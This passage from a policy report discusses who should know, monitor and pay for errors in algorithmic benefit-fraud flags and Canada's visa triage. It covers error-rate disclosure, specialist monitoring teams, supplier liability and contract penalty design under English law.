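Publishing the error rates would make self-assessment less of a problem. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat both developers and public bodies as agents of the public who may use secrecy for their own benefit. They argue that an organisation can disclose error rates without helping people to cheat or revealing trade secrets. This seems right for the fraud tool, because knowing that one flag in four is correct would not help a fraudster avoid being flagged.

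Cofone and Strandburg would also presume that an organisation should disclose more if errors differ strongly between groups, unless it can justify the secrecy. DWP's finding about flags on older claimants could well trigger that presumption.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board similarly consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

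### Specialists who watch the system

A public body can divide oversight among its staff. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital in which doctors judge individual outputs while somebody else monitors the system as a whole. That person needs to recognise technical failures but does not have to be a doctor. In a benefits office, officials would investigate claims and a small team would watch the pattern of results.

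The team can detect a fall in accuracy more reliably because it has more results to compare. Suppose fraudsters change their methods and the share of correct flags falls from 25% to 15%. An official who investigates 50 flags would expect to find 12 or 13 frauds before the change and seven or eight after it, and might attribute the difference to chance. A team that combined the results of 1,000 investigations would expect to find about 250 frauds before and 150 after, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

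The team would still depend on officials to investigate properly and on claimants to report mistakes. Ditz and colleagues include a way for a system's users to report problems directly to the overseers. Complaints and successful appeals could serve the same purpose in a benefits office, if they reached the monitoring team as well as the official who made the decision.

Specialist teams also create a security risk. Ditz and colleagues, who focus on this risk, warn that attackers may bribe, threaten or deceive overseers. A corrupt monitor who could change the threshold might let through thousands of claims, whereas a corrupt benefits officer can approve only those assigned to them. Requiring a second person to approve threshold changes would be safer.

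Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that expertise depends on relationships, so dividing up the tasks is not enough. Professionals develop expertise by consulting and disagreeing with each other, working with developers, and dealing with the people their decisions affect. An official who gets a score that looks certain may stop asking a colleague for a second opinion, and both then lose one of the ways they learn.

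An experienced official who works closely with the fraud tool's developers can tell an analyst which refusals were only for missing documents, so that the next version does not learn to flag people who are bad at paperwork. Banks's essay is theoretical and does not test whether closer relationships reduce errors. These relationships also take time, and if everyone contributes to oversight, it can become unclear who has to act.

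### Canada's visa triage

In Canada's system for sorting overseas visitor visa applications, an applicant can end up with nobody to explain what happened. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared official documents about the system with 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration.

Official documents describe several safeguards. IRCC completed the impact assessment that Canada's directive requires, answering 65 questions about risks and 41 about how it would reduce them. The National Research Council reviewed the model, a decision tree (a branching series of tests that a person can follow), and praised its transparency. The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Officers make every refusal, and IRCC does not share the triage rules or the system's analysis of a file with them.

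Hiding the analysis protects officers from automation bias, just as DWP protects its employees by hiding the fraud score. But it leaves officers unable to explain why the system sorted a file as it did, although they can explain why they refused the visa. The staff who built the model can explain the decision tree, but they did not decide the case. The outside reviewers mainly examined the modelling, not how officers make decisions. The applicant therefore cannot get a full account from any of them, even if they all did their jobs properly.

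Applicants try to work out the rules together. One Reddit user said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others discussed how much money was enough, or whether an American visa would speed things up. Das and colleagues call this an epistemic asymmetry because the government can interpret the system but the applicants cannot.

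They identify two further gaps. The official documents emphasise uniform rules, but applicants believe that their nationality and where they apply from affect how long they wait and how closely officials examine them. IRCC rated the system as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, whereas applicants worried that delays and refusals could make them lose a job offer or give birth without their parents' help.

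The Reddit posts do not represent applicants in general, and only about 5% of them fell into the three topics specific to these visas. The study does not show that the triage system caused any particular delay or refusal, and an applicant would find that just as hard to prove. IRCC could remedy this by naming an office that can see both the triage record and the officer's reasons, and must explain them to the applicant. The officer could then remain unaware of the system's analysis.

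### The supplier that built it

The supplier has the most control over how the tool works. It can inspect the code and training data, and if one customer finds a fault, it can correct the fault for all of them. A small council that buys a fraud tool may have neither the access nor the staff to do this.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The committee heard from experts, regulators and technology companies, and found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less power and fewer resources than the developers, and are less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

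The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations would give both developers and deployers due diligence duties, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for protections covering the entire supply chain in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) also listed liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's approach, although it focused mainly on the most advanced general-purpose AI.

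The committee's principle can point to the supplier, the authority or the official, depending on what went wrong. A supplier is best placed to prevent a coding error, but the authority decides how many flags each official must handle, and only the official can prevent a refusal that ignores a letter in the file. DWP is both developer and deployer of its model, so it has no outside supplier to blame.

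Suppliers also lack some of the necessary knowledge. If a supplier tested the tool from the worked example in a city with more fraud, it could correctly report that 64% of flags were right, although only about 25% would be right for the authority that buys the tool. The supplier cannot work out the lower figure without the authority's data, and it has a commercial reason to advertise the 64%.

### How large a penalty can a contract carry?

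Public bodies could use contracts to give suppliers a stronger reason to prevent errors. For example, a supplier that provides both an AI system and staff to check it could promise to pay a fixed sum if the service fails. Bauer models how large this sum can be before courts refuse to enforce the promise in full.

In the model, a provider tells its clients that its staff can take over when the AI makes a mistake. Clients cannot see whether this is true, especially while the AI is working well. A provider with capable staff can show that it has them by promising a large payment for failure, because a provider without them could not afford to make the same promise. Whether this works depends on four things:

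- **The enforceable multiple.** This is the largest payment that courts will enforce, as a multiple of the client's actual loss.
- **Reachable capital.** The provider, with its insurance, must have enough money to pay.
- **Provability.** This is the chance that the client can prove a failure that has happened.
- **Shared AI error.** If the AI used for checking is based on the same model as the AI that did the work, both may make the same mistake, and the failure is harder to establish.

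Suppose a failure would cost an authority £100,000. The authority would have an 80% chance of proving it, but shared error reduces that by a quarter, to 60%. The provider must then promise to pay about £167,000 for a proven failure, because 60% of that is £100,000. The promise does not work if courts will enforce only £100,000, or if the provider can pay only £150,000.

English courts can enforce a promised payment larger than the loss. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Cavendish* judgment, the payment must not be out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the recipient. Bauer assumes that a court would count effective human oversight as such an interest only if the payment could distinguish capable providers from the rest. If so, the size of the payment that courts enforce depends partly on what the market already expects them to enforce.

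Bauer's figures for England show how this can become self-fulfilling. Bauer assumes that courts enforce four times the loss if they recognise the interest, and only the loss itself if they do not. If the market expects a multiple of 2.5, promises can work in about 77% of cases, so the average multiple that courts enforce is about 3.3. The market then expects more, and the average rises to four. If the market expects only 1.5, promises can work in about 1% of cases, and the average falls towards one. The tipping point is an expected multiple of about 1.77. An expectation that reproduces itself, such as one or four, is called a fixed point.

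If insurers withdraw cover and providers' reachable capital stays below about 1.77 times the loss for long enough, the law can pass the tipping point and the enforceable multiple falls to one. It does not recover just because insurance returns. Bauer concludes that keeping a modest amount of cover available during a shortage may do more good than restoring a larger amount later.

Bauer used the proof checker Lean to verify part of the mathematics, including the existence of fixed points and the core of the argument that the fall can be irreversible. This does not show that courts will behave as the model assumes. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised effective human oversight as a legitimate interest in this sense, and accepts that a single ruling rejecting that interest could leave providers liable only for ordinary compensation. The figures for England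 also rest on one line of cases and on assumptions about typical contracts, not on data about how courts treat AI suppliers.

An authority may be able to avoid the problem by adjusting the price instead of imposing a penalty, because the *Cavendish* test does not apply to a genuine price adjustment. For example, the annual fee could fall if an audit found that fewer than 20% of flags were right. The auditor would have to investigate a sample of claims independently, because if the contract counted every refusal as a correct flag, the supplier would profit from wrongful refusals. The contract would also need a limit on missed fraud, or the supplier could improve its score by flagging only the most obvious cases.

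Either kind of clause would compensate the authority. An honest claimant who missed a rent payment would get none of the money unless the authority chose to pass it on.

### Who would know, monitor and pay for the fraud flag?

The table applies the three answers to the worked example and assumes that the authority bought the tool from an outside supplier.

| Where the expertise sits | Who would know the error rate | Who would monitor the tool | Who would pay if a claim for damages succeeded |
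|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Each official, very roughly, from their own cases | Nobody across the whole caseload | Usually the authority, though the official might face discipline |
| Public body | Its analysts, from investigated flags and random checks | A specialist team | The authority |
| Supplier | The supplier for its own tests, but for live claims only if the authority shares the outcomes | The supplier, using the authority's data | Usually the authority, which might recover money under the contract |

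The last column hardly changes, because moving the expertise does not by itself move liability. In England, the claimant might well get nothing under all three arrangements. Where the expertise sits has more effect on whether anyone notices the errors.

The missed frauds are the hardest errors to find. Only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a random check of 500 would find about two. No official could work out the miss rate from an ordinary caseload. Only the authority, not the supplier, can order these checks, which is a strong reason for it to employ the people who measure errors.

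Staff time is another reason to put the statistical expertise in a monitoring team rather than in every official. A week's course in statistics for 1,000 officials would use about 23 working years, enough to staff a team of five for more than four years, and the authority would have to train the officials' replacements too. If each official instead spent an hour on a page of guidance about the tool, the total would be only about seven months of one person's time. Officials need that hour because the monitoring team's figures do not help a claimant whose official has never seen them.

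The authority would also have to decide who acts on the figures. If the share of correct flags fell to 15%, the monitoring team could tell officials and the supplier could retrain the model, but someone would have to decide whether to keep using the tool in the meantime. A named senior manager with the power to suspend the tool could make that decision and be accountable for it, if the authority could still process claims by hand.
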